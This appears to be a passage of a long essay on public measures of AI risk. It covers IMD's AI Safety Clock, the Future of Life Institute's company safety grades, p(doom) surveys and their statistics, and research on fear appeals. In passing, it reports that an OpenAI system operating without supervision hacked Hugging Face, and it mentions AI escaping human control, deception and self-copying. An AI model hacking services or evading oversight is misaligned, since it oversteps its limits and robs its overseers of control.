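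It is also unclear how regulation affects the setting. IMD calls regulation central to its assessment and believes effective rules could turn the clock back, but regulation is not one of the three dimensions. In March 2026 the European Union was enforcing its AI law while the US government was trying to override state laws. Readers learned only the net result, two minutes forward, and not how many minutes, if any, the European law had taken off. IMD also discussed job cuts at the payments company Block and the share of women's jobs at risk from automation. These issues are serious but have little obvious bearing on whether AI escapes human control, and nobody outside IMD can tell whether they affected the setting.

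IMD listed some developments that might move the clock next, such as agents that run continuously across several organisations with little oversight, or models that plan over long periods and coordinate with other AI systems. The list helps outsiders check whether the clock moves when these developments occur. It would be more helpful if it gave a number of minutes for each.

IMD describes the clock as a signal of trends, not a prediction. But people can easily read a prediction into a hand that moves steadily towards midnight. The clock moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months, and at that pace it would reach midnight in the late summer of 2028, though nothing IMD has published supports that date.

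### Why the rule matters

As an invented example, suppose a panel scores AI at 60 out of 100 for sophistication, 40 for autonomy and 20 for execution. An index of 0 corresponds to 60 minutes to midnight, and an index of 100 corresponds to midnight. The table shows three reasonable ways to combine the scores into an index.

| Rule | Calculation | Index | Minutes to midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (60 + 40 + 20) / 3 | 40 | 36 |
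| Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 30 + 12 + 4 | 46 | 32.4 |
| Geometric mean | Cube root of 60 × 40 × 20 | 36.3 | 38.2 |

The readings differ by almost six minutes, which is more than IMD has ever moved its clock in a single update.

Unlike the other two, the geometric mean multiplies the scores. If the score for execution were zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other scores were, while the equally weighted average would still be 33. IMD argues that even a highly sophisticated and autonomous AI poses only a limited risk if it cannot carry out its plans, which supports multiplying the scores.

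The choice also affects which kind of progress looks most dangerous. From the scores above, a 20-point rise in execution would add about 9 points to the geometric mean, but the same rise in sophistication would add fewer than 4. With equal weights, either would add about 7. A government deciding whether to worry more about robots or better reasoning would need to know which rule the panel used.

Somebody also has to decide what a score of 100 means. An AI system might score 60 if 100 stands for the ability of the best human experts, but 5 if it stands for the most capable system anyone could ever build, and nobody knows how capable that system would be.

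### A report card for companies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index began in December 2024 with six companies, as Hardin (2024), in *Major AI Companies Have 'Significant Gaps' in Safety Measures*, announced. The fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment:** whether a company tests its systems for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders test them.
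- **Current harms:** scores on safety tests, the handling of serious incidents, and military use.
- **Safety frameworks:** whether a company has published rules that link levels of danger to specific safeguards.
- **Existential safety:** plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability:** the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
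- **Information sharing:** openness about products and risks, voluntary commitments, and lobbying.

The institute's staff gather evidence, most of it public, and send it to seven reviewers, along with the companies' survey answers. The reviewers include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford. The reviewers give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. The institute converts the letters into numbers (4 for an A, 2 for a C, 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

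The table shows the latest grades beside the scores from the two previous editions, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 score | December 2025 score | July 2026 score | July 2026 grade | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
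| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | F | F |

Because the institute publishes the domain grades, readers can recalculate the result with weights of their own, which they cannot do with IMD's clock. Existential safety counts for a sixth of the overall grade, the same as information sharing. Someone who cares mainly about extinction might want it to count for half. Anthropic's average, worked out from its published letters, would then fall from 2.55 to 2.05. (The official score of 2.66 is higher, presumably because the letters round each domain score down.)

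Grades within a single domain are harder to interpret. One reviewer wrote that "Anthropic's retreat on its safety framework has undermined safety frameworks across the board", because the company had replaced a promise to pause development unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ in December 2025 to B− in July 2026. The reviewers may have thought the framework's strengths, such as its detail and provision for outside checks, outweighed the retreat. Or different people may have graded the domain, since Trager was new to the panel. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

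Small differences in grade deserve little attention. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03. If five reviewers graded each domain, three of them could have caused a drop that size by each lowering one domain's grade from B to B−. The report also gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

The grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and cannot verify what companies report about themselves. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs. The ranking is easy to misread as well. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, began by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts,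 although those experts had given it a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety.

### What the companies did about it

The Future of Life Institute hopes that the Index will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Companies have mostly responded with general statements. When the December 2025 edition came out, OpenAI told Reuters that it shared its safety research and tested its models rigorously, and xAI sent what appeared to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies" (Kachwala, 2025, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*). Anthropic, Meta and the three Chinese companies did not comment.

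Mistral, a French company that came last in July 2026, made a more substantial objection, telling Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the Index penalises companies for releasing their models openly, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The objection has some merit for one indicator, which measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it. It does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open models, and both scored higher.

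Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and took the number of replies as a sign that companies care. Five of the nine companies replied in 2026. But *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of eight replied in December 2025. xAI has since stopped replying. Replying is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company has a reason to do it even if it plans to change nothing else.

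The most promising sign that AI companies have changed their conduct is in their whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reported in July that OpenAI had published its full policy, while Anthropic had published only fragments. That December, Anthropic published a policy for staff who suspect that the company is breaking its own safety framework, but it does not cover other kinds of misconduct.

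The Index may not deserve all the credit, however. In July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders who want to report risks, launched a campaign for publication that gathered more than 35 signatories, according to its article *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes AIWI's public and private lobbying, and a California law of September 2025 that strengthened protection for AI whistleblowers. OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, before the first Index, following a public row over its restrictive non-disclosure agreements.

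The Index may still have helped indirectly. The campaign's appeal, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, cited the Index's finding that Anthropic and three other companies had no public policy. AIWI also contributed to this part of the Index by supporting the institute's research on whistleblowing policies, so the two efforts are hard to separate.

The pressure has not been enough on larger matters. Anthropic's overall score barely changed between July 2025 and July 2026. The reviewers found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their systems became too dangerous. These companies presumably have the most to lose from a bad grade.

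### What a citizen can do with them

The report card names nine companies and recommends changes to each, whereas someone who hears that IMD's clock has moved to 18 minutes does not learn who caused the move or who could reverse it. For example, the report card advises OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind to make clear who can stop a release without top executives' agreement. Voters can ask legislators to require these changes, and employees can ask for them at work. In terms of Witte's model of fear appeals, the recommendations give people a remedy to consider as well as a threat.

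The grades are more useful to people who want to argue for common rules than to people choosing a chatbot. A customer who leaves xAI for Anthropic goes from a company with an overall grade of F to one with a C+, but one reviewer called even Anthropic's plan for extreme risks "entirely inadequate". The panel also thinks companies weaken their promises because competitors do, and customers cannot fix that by switching.

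The report card also cannot show whether the overall danger is rising. Every company could improve its grades while its systems became more dangerous, if the systems' abilities grew faster than the precautions. IMD's clock does estimate the overall danger, though nobody can check the estimate.

### The publishers' interests and the borrowed clock

IMD sells AI courses to executives and advertises them on the same page as the clock. When it moved the hand in September 2025, its dean of executive education said that the higher stakes meant leaders "must be AI-literate". An alarming clock is therefore good publicity for the school, although there is no evidence that this has influenced where it sets the hand.

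The Future of Life Institute has a political interest. Its home page lists the Index beside Protect What's Human, its multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. One indicator in the Index is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement in favour of banning superintelligence unless the public supports it and its developers can control it. The institute counts that statement among its own projects, so companies can get credit for agreeing with the institute. The credit cannot be large, since Z.ai got a D for information sharing even though its chief executive signed the statement.

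Axios points out that several reviewers are well known for their concern about advanced AI. A panel of sceptics would probably have focused less on existential safety and given higher grades. But the institute names its reviewers and publishes the evidence it gave them, so sceptics could use the same evidence to grade the companies themselves. The institute also does not seem to favour its supporters, since xAI received a failing grade even though its owner, Elon Musk, was an early supporter.

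Another objection is that using a clock as its symbol gives IMD authority it has not earned. IMD says it drew on the Doomsday Clock because that clock "has been effective in raising awareness about nuclear risks". But scientists and security experts set the Doomsday Clock, whereas two business specialists wrote IMD's announcements, and the school concedes that "few, if any, true experts exist in the AGI risk space".

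The objection is fair, because people who see a clock hand near midnight may well assume that experts like the Bulletin's set it. Criticising IMD for having a weaker method than the Bulletin would be less fair, since the Bulletin has no published rule for setting its clock either. IMD also openly acknowledges that its clock draws on the Bulletin's, and it covers the loss of human control over AI, which the Bulletin's 2026 statement does not discuss.

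Anyone can publish a clock, however, and each publisher chooses its own midnight and its own way of measuring the distance to it. In February 2026 the website INHUMAIN.AI set its own, *The AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), at eight minutes to midnight, when IMD's stood at 20 minutes and the Bulletin's at 85 seconds. These differences don't show that AI is a fairly distant danger next to nuclear war, or that one of the publishers made a mistake.

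## Extinction probabilities as public numbers

Many AI researchers and executives express their fears about AI as a percentage, known as p(doom). The term began as insiders' slang, and journalists and politicians now quote these figures.

### How p(doom) became public

The term "p(doom)" seems to go back to 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and two of the field's most respected researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn publicly about AI. By 2024 an Australian rock band had named its record label after it.

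Officials and campaigners also began to use p(doom). Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites Bengio's estimate of 20 per cent and a range of 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among its grounds for halting the race to build superintelligence. In September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the risk above 10 per cent within a decade, Scribner (2026) explained the term to Axios readers in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The highest estimate in the article was 99.99 per cent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the low end, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thought doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

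Even people who give these numbers may have little confidence in them. Hinton, whose figure is 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In 2024 he had said that this figure allowed for the views of others and that his personal impression was more than 50 per cent. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor quoted in Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026), calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific".

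### A statement without a number

The best-known warning about AI contains no probability. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called for making the danger of human extinction by AI "a global priority", like nuclear war and pandemics. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

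People with a p(doom) of 1 per cent and 90 per cent could sign the sentence equally readily, which helps explain the long list of names. It was also easy for the public to accept. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters in which 70 per cent agreed with it. But the voters did not have to choose which other priority should give way, so the poll measured their concern about the risk but not its salience.

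### One survey, several headlines

The most quoted expert figures come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group. In autumn 2023 it invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues to take a survey, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results. Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly all of them also assigned probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, to possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans, from extremely good to extremely bad.

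| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The medians and means differ because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose five researchers answer 1, 2, 5, 20 and 60 per cent. The median is the middle answer, 5 per cent. The mean is the total, 88, divided by five, or 17.6 per cent. If the most worried researcher answered 99 per cent instead of 60, the mean would rise to 25.4 per cent and the median would stay at 5.

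Writers could therefore take very different figures from the same survey, all of them correct. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 all gave some version of a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. IT Brew (2024) called this the "average estimate", which many readers would take to be the mean. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean, 14.4 per cent. The treaty proposal instead reports that 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

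The median is the better measure of what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is better for calculating an expected loss, if each respondent is equally likely to be right. But the mean depends heavily on the most extreme answers, which may not be the most carefully considered. Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent, warns that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

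The answers are also inconsistent, whichever average is used. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so the second question in the table describes a narrower event than the first and should get a lower answer, but it got a higher one. Different people answered the two questions, but chance alone would produce a gap this large between the means less than 1% of the time. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

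Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5 per cent, so that figure cannot be due to committed worriers.

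This is a good defence of the survey as a measure of opinion, but the opinions may still be poor forecasts. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents' expected date for human-level AI moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the wording. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction did not change, which is odd if having less time to prepare makes disaster more likely. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by the end of October 2025.

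### Specialists, superforecasters and newer surveys

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together AI specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting political and economic events. For several months they exchanged arguments about the risk of extinction by 2100, with cash incentives for persuading one another. The specialists' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in outlook that went well beyond AI.

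Past research gives some reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate, because trained forecasters have tended to be more accurate than subject experts. That record may not carry over to AI. Kestin and Soares point out that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021. Underestimating the speed of AI progress may not mean that forecasters also underestimated the risk of extinction, but it makes their figure harder to treat as neutral.

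Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies added no new precautions. The highest mean estimate, 21.5 per cent, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design and copying itself.

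"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. Scribner put a chart of these results in the article on how AI could kill everyone, where a reader could easily mistake 21.5 per cent for the chance of extinction. The estimate depends heavily on the threshold. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent when they set the threshold at 800 million deaths by 2030.

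Estimates also depend on who is surveyed. In February 2026, 59 people who were due to attend a meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Most people invited to such a meeting have already decided that the danger is serious. By contrast, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or those who are already worried may be more likely to study them.

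### Time span, outcome and condition

Two estimates of p(doom) are comparable only if they cover the same period and outcome and make the same assumptions about what people do in the meantime. The table compares some of the figures above on these three points.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 100 years | None stated | 5% (median) |
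| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | None stated | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | None stated | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion lost, or similar | To 2030 | No new precautions | 21.5% (mean) |
| The same experts | The same | To 2030 | Practical precautions | 12% (mean) |

The same probability can mean very different things over different periods. If the risk were 10 per cent in every decade, the risk over a century would be about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10). The risk from AI may not be spread evenly, since many people expect most of it to come soon after AI overtakes human abilities. Even so, 10 per cent within a decade is a much more urgent claim than 10 per cent by 2100.

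In April 2023, the researcher Paul Christiano estimated that there was about a 50 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20 per cent chance that AI would take over. Within a week, a British newspaper ran the headline "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". Disempowerment is also vaguer than extinction. Several respondents to the February 2026 survey said they would not call it disempowerment if AI ran the world in accordance with human values.

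The conditions attached to an extinction probability are the easiest part to overlook. Kestin and Soares put the first AI Impacts question to an audience at Harvard, but added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The original question left respondents to guess what governments would do. The audience's median answer was about 50 per cent even before the event began, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the added instruction may have raised the answers.

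### An estimate that falls when people act on it

Suppose an expert thinks the chance of extinction is 30 per cent if companies develop AI unimpeded and 5 per cent if governments control it strictly. The expert puts the chance of strict control at 20 per cent, so the overall estimate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5, or 25 per cent. The public hears this figure and demands action, and the chance of strict control rises to 80 per cent. The overall estimate is now 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5, or 10 per cent.

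The expert's view of the technology has not changed, and the original 25 per cent was not a mistake. But critics could cite the lower figure, or the fact that no disaster happened, as proof that the warning was exaggerated. An overall estimate can mislead in the other direction too. Someone may put the risk at 1 per cent because they trust governments to step in. If they then cite that 1 per cent as a reason for governments to stay out, they are arguing against the intervention their estimate assumes.

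A reader made a similar point about asteroids in a comment on an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists then at Princeton. If engineers were certain to deflect an asteroid, the overall chance of an impact would be close to zero, but canceling the mission for that reason would be absurd. Astronomers can calculate what the risk would be without a mission. The reader doubted that anyone could do the same for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as an ordinary part of making a good product.

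Asking experts for an estimate under each of two policies, as Saeri and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem. Their experts thought that practical, cost-effective precautions would cut the chance of dangerous capabilities causing a catastrophe from 21.5 to 12 per cent. That difference is more useful to a minister than either figure alone, because it is an estimate of what a policy would achieve. But the survey described the precautions in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined safety tests while another imagined a licensing system. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, also stresses how little anyone knows about how society will react to future AI.

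### The case against using the numbers

The essay itself, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, makes the fullest case against giving these numbers any weight in government. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that restricts people because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to them.
2. Only three things could justify it: similar past cases, a sound model, or the forecaster's record.
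3. No past case is similar enough to extinction caused by AI.
4. Nobody has a sound model of how likely it is.
5. Nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting it.

Therefore governments should not base policy on such probabilities.

The third premise concerns the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a risk. In car insurance, choosing a slightly different set might change the estimate by 20 per cent. For AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution, but neither helps estimate whether humans could lose control of a machine cleverer than themselves. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far would be no better because, as titotal observes, it would probably give a very low figure that describes today's systems, not the ones people fear.

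Narayanan and Kapoor accept model-based estimates for only one extinction risk, asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from them to large ones, and can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much the dust would darken the sky. There is much less evidence for modelling AI risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of it "feelings dressed up as numbers". Bengio is one of the few people to have shown how they reached a p(doom). In 2023 he gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a better than even chance that the AI or its users would then act against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives at least 25 per cent, slightly above his own figure of about 20 per cent, and both inputs are guesses.

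If one forecaster always reports the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, the second exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Forecasts are commonly graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The second forecaster does worse only on events with a probability below 1 per cent, and only by a tiny amount. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecast different sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster came out ahead.

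That figure depends on an unfavourable set-up. One or two thousand forecasts would be enough if both people forecast the same events, so that luck affects them equally, and if every event had a true probability below 1 per cent, so that no forecasts were wasted. It is therefore possible in principle to catch people who exaggerate small risks. But the test would have to use events such as bank failures and dam collapses, and someone who is good at forecasting those may be no good at predicting what superintelligent AI would do.

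Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published numbers are probably too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and within the AI safety community a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. Some scoring rules also push estimates up, because they impose an infinite penalty on a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens.

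There is more evidence about AI's behaviour now than when they wrote. Geo News reports that in 2026, OpenAI technology operating outside human supervision hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. But there is no accepted way to calculate how much such an incident should raise a p(doom), so the fourth premise still holds.

### Replies to the argument

The main reply is that governments cannot avoid making an estimate. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that deciding to rush or regulate a technology is already a bet on a guess about the future. If officials ignore the guesses of thousands of informed people, they will rely on their own, which nobody will have written down or examined. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay added that if the risk is unknowable, it is hard to see how the two can be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary.

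Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it does not make the risk small. If the risk is large, people who never agreed to it will bear the consequences of leaving AI unrestricted.

Policymakers can make some decisions without a reliable estimate of extinction risk. Suppose a safety rule would halve that risk, and extinction is valued, very conservatively, at a loss of $100 trillion, about a year of the world's output. A rule costing $1 billion a year is then worth having if the yearly risk is above 0.002 per cent, and one costing $10 billion a year if it is above 0.02 per cent. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent comes to about 0.005 per cent a year, and the specialists' 3 per cent to about 0.04 per cent. Both groups should therefore accept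 the $1 billion rule, but only the specialists should accept the $10 billion one.

This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates. But their advice does not settle whether to adopt an expensive measure, such as a long pause in AI development. That depends on whose estimate is nearer the truth, even if people refuse to discuss the estimates.

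Another reply is that using numbers reveals disagreements that would be hidden by words alone. "Unlikely" meant a probability of 10 to 40 per cent in the AI Impacts survey, but 5 to 20 per cent in Kestin and Soares's. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Khan's estimate of a 15 per cent chance of doom as evidence that numbers confuse people, because experts were bewildered to hear it described as optimism. But if Khan had said only "I'm an optimist", nobody would have learned how large a risk that optimism included.

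Finally, wide disagreement among experts is worth knowing about. Grace says people often assumed that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey showed that this was false. If there were a decisive argument that AI was safe, or that it was fatal, most specialists would probably have heard it and given estimates near 0 or 100 per cent. The disagreement justifies investigating the danger seriously, but it does not mean that the truth lies in the middle of the range. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that policymakers could use the estimates as a signal that some experts are worried, but they think a plain statement like the one from 2023 conveys this better.

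### What lay people make of the numbers

Ordinary people's estimates of very small risks depend heavily on how researchers ask. Grace and colleagues describe what they call an extreme example from Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), who asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. The answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between one in 20 and one in 20 million. People gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

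The median American's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of human extinction this century, reported in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, is hard to interpret because some people may say "5 per cent" to mean "small but possible", and might accept one in a million just as readily. The same doubt applies to AI researchers, though less strongly. Grace and colleagues expect the researchers' quantitative training to help, and think it unlikely that people who had already considered the subject would give radically lower answers after seeing more examples.

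AI Impacts asked 671 AI researchers about people's concerns over future AI risks, and 55 per cent thought these concerns were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet the researchers' own median probability of extinction or disempowerment by AI was 5 per cent, the same as the American public's figure for extinction from any cause.

Readers also have to decide whether a number is large. IT Brew responded to the survey's result with "Phew" and then asked, "is 5% good or bad?" Asteroid 2024 YR4 threatened a city at most, yet space agencies took a 3.1 per cent chance of impact seriously. By that standard, a 5 per cent chance of human extinction is very bad, but the percentages don't show that the asteroid figure came from measurements of an orbit and the AI figure from a survey of opinion.

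Less is known about how people respond when experts give conflicting estimates of AI risk. A reader who sees both 0.38 per cent and 3 per cent might average them, believe whichever group they already trusted, or decide that nobody knows. Newspapers could at least report the spread in plain terms. For example, they could write that on the first AI Impacts question, half the researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5 per cent or less, while at least four in ten put it at 10 per cent or more.

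## Experiments on what AI warnings do to opinion

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers and campaigners showed thousands of people warnings about AI and measured what changed. Some concluded that talk of extinction makes people more worried, others that it motivates people less than any other warning about AI. Both conclusions can be right, because the studies measured different things. The older and much larger body of research on fear appeals in general gives an idea of how much effect a single warning can have.

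### What frightening messages achieve

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages had a modest effect, shifting attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message would score higher than 61 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect.

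Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, found almost the same average, 0.31, for intentions and behaviour. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent reviews, because Albarracín worked on both and the newer one reuses about half of the older one's samples.

Witte's model predicts that a frightening message works if people believe in the remedy and backfires if they do not. Tannenbaum and colleagues found support only for a milder version. Frightening messages worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, but those without one did no harm on average, and the researchers found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

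Bigsby and Albarracín distinguished between reassuring readers that a remedy works (a vaccine prevents tetanus) and reassuring them that they can carry it out (getting the vaccine is easy). Fear appeals that included the first kind of reassurance had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't. Fear appeals had about the same effect with the second kind (0.29) as without it (0.31). Only one of the studies varied the two kinds separately, so the result depends on comparing messages that may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that evidence that a licensing law prevents accidents would strengthen a warning about AI more than an assurance that writing to a legislator is easy.

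*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensive reactions. But people can be defensive about a message and still move a little in the intended direction. A campaigner who offers no remedy will therefore probably have a weaker effect than one who does, but is less likely to lose people already persuaded than Witte's model implies. Experiments may miss some of the harm, because participants have agreed to read the message, while a frightened newspaper reader can turn the page.

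Most of this research also does not measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated. That study tested a flipchart about tetanus with and without a fear appeal, and uptake was the same.

### Risks that one person cannot avoid

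The results may not carry over to AI, since 80 per cent of the messages in the newer review were about health. About half the samples were people aged 18 to 22. On average, three-quarters of the participants were women, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found fear appeals more effective among women. Fear appeals also worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting a vaccination, than when they recommended repeated action, which political pressure on AI companies would probably require.

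Bigsby and Albarracín put the average effect at 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for messages about the environment and society. With an effect of 0.06, the average person who saw the message would score higher than 52 per cent of the comparison group. Only 11 of the 158 comparisons were about the environment and society, so other environmental messages might have larger effects, but these 11 are the closest cases in the review to a danger that nobody can escape alone.

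A much larger "megastudy" has since tested many messages about climate change in many countries. Messages about its dire consequences increased people's willingness to share information on social media the most, by 12 per cent, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). Among climate sceptics, however, the same messages reduced support for climate policy. The researchers, writing in Scientific American, reported no effect on policy support or climate beliefs in the sample as a whole. They also found that the dire messages reduced the effort people put into a task that led to trees being planted. A frightening message may therefore spread well but make its readers less willing to do anything difficult.

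Campaigners need not avoid emotion. Sustainability Online's *Emotion can be more effective than scientific information in promoting climate action* describes a review by researchers in Geneva of 71 studies with 216,000 participants. Emotional messages did better than purely factual ones, but the article's examples are emotional stories and appeals to wonder at nature, not warnings of danger. Messages telling people that success depended largely on them had little or no effect, much like the messages in the health studies that assured people of their own ability.

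### Do warnings about AI make people more concerned?

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, ran the largest experiments on extinction warnings. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they recruited 10,800 people online for three experiments between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

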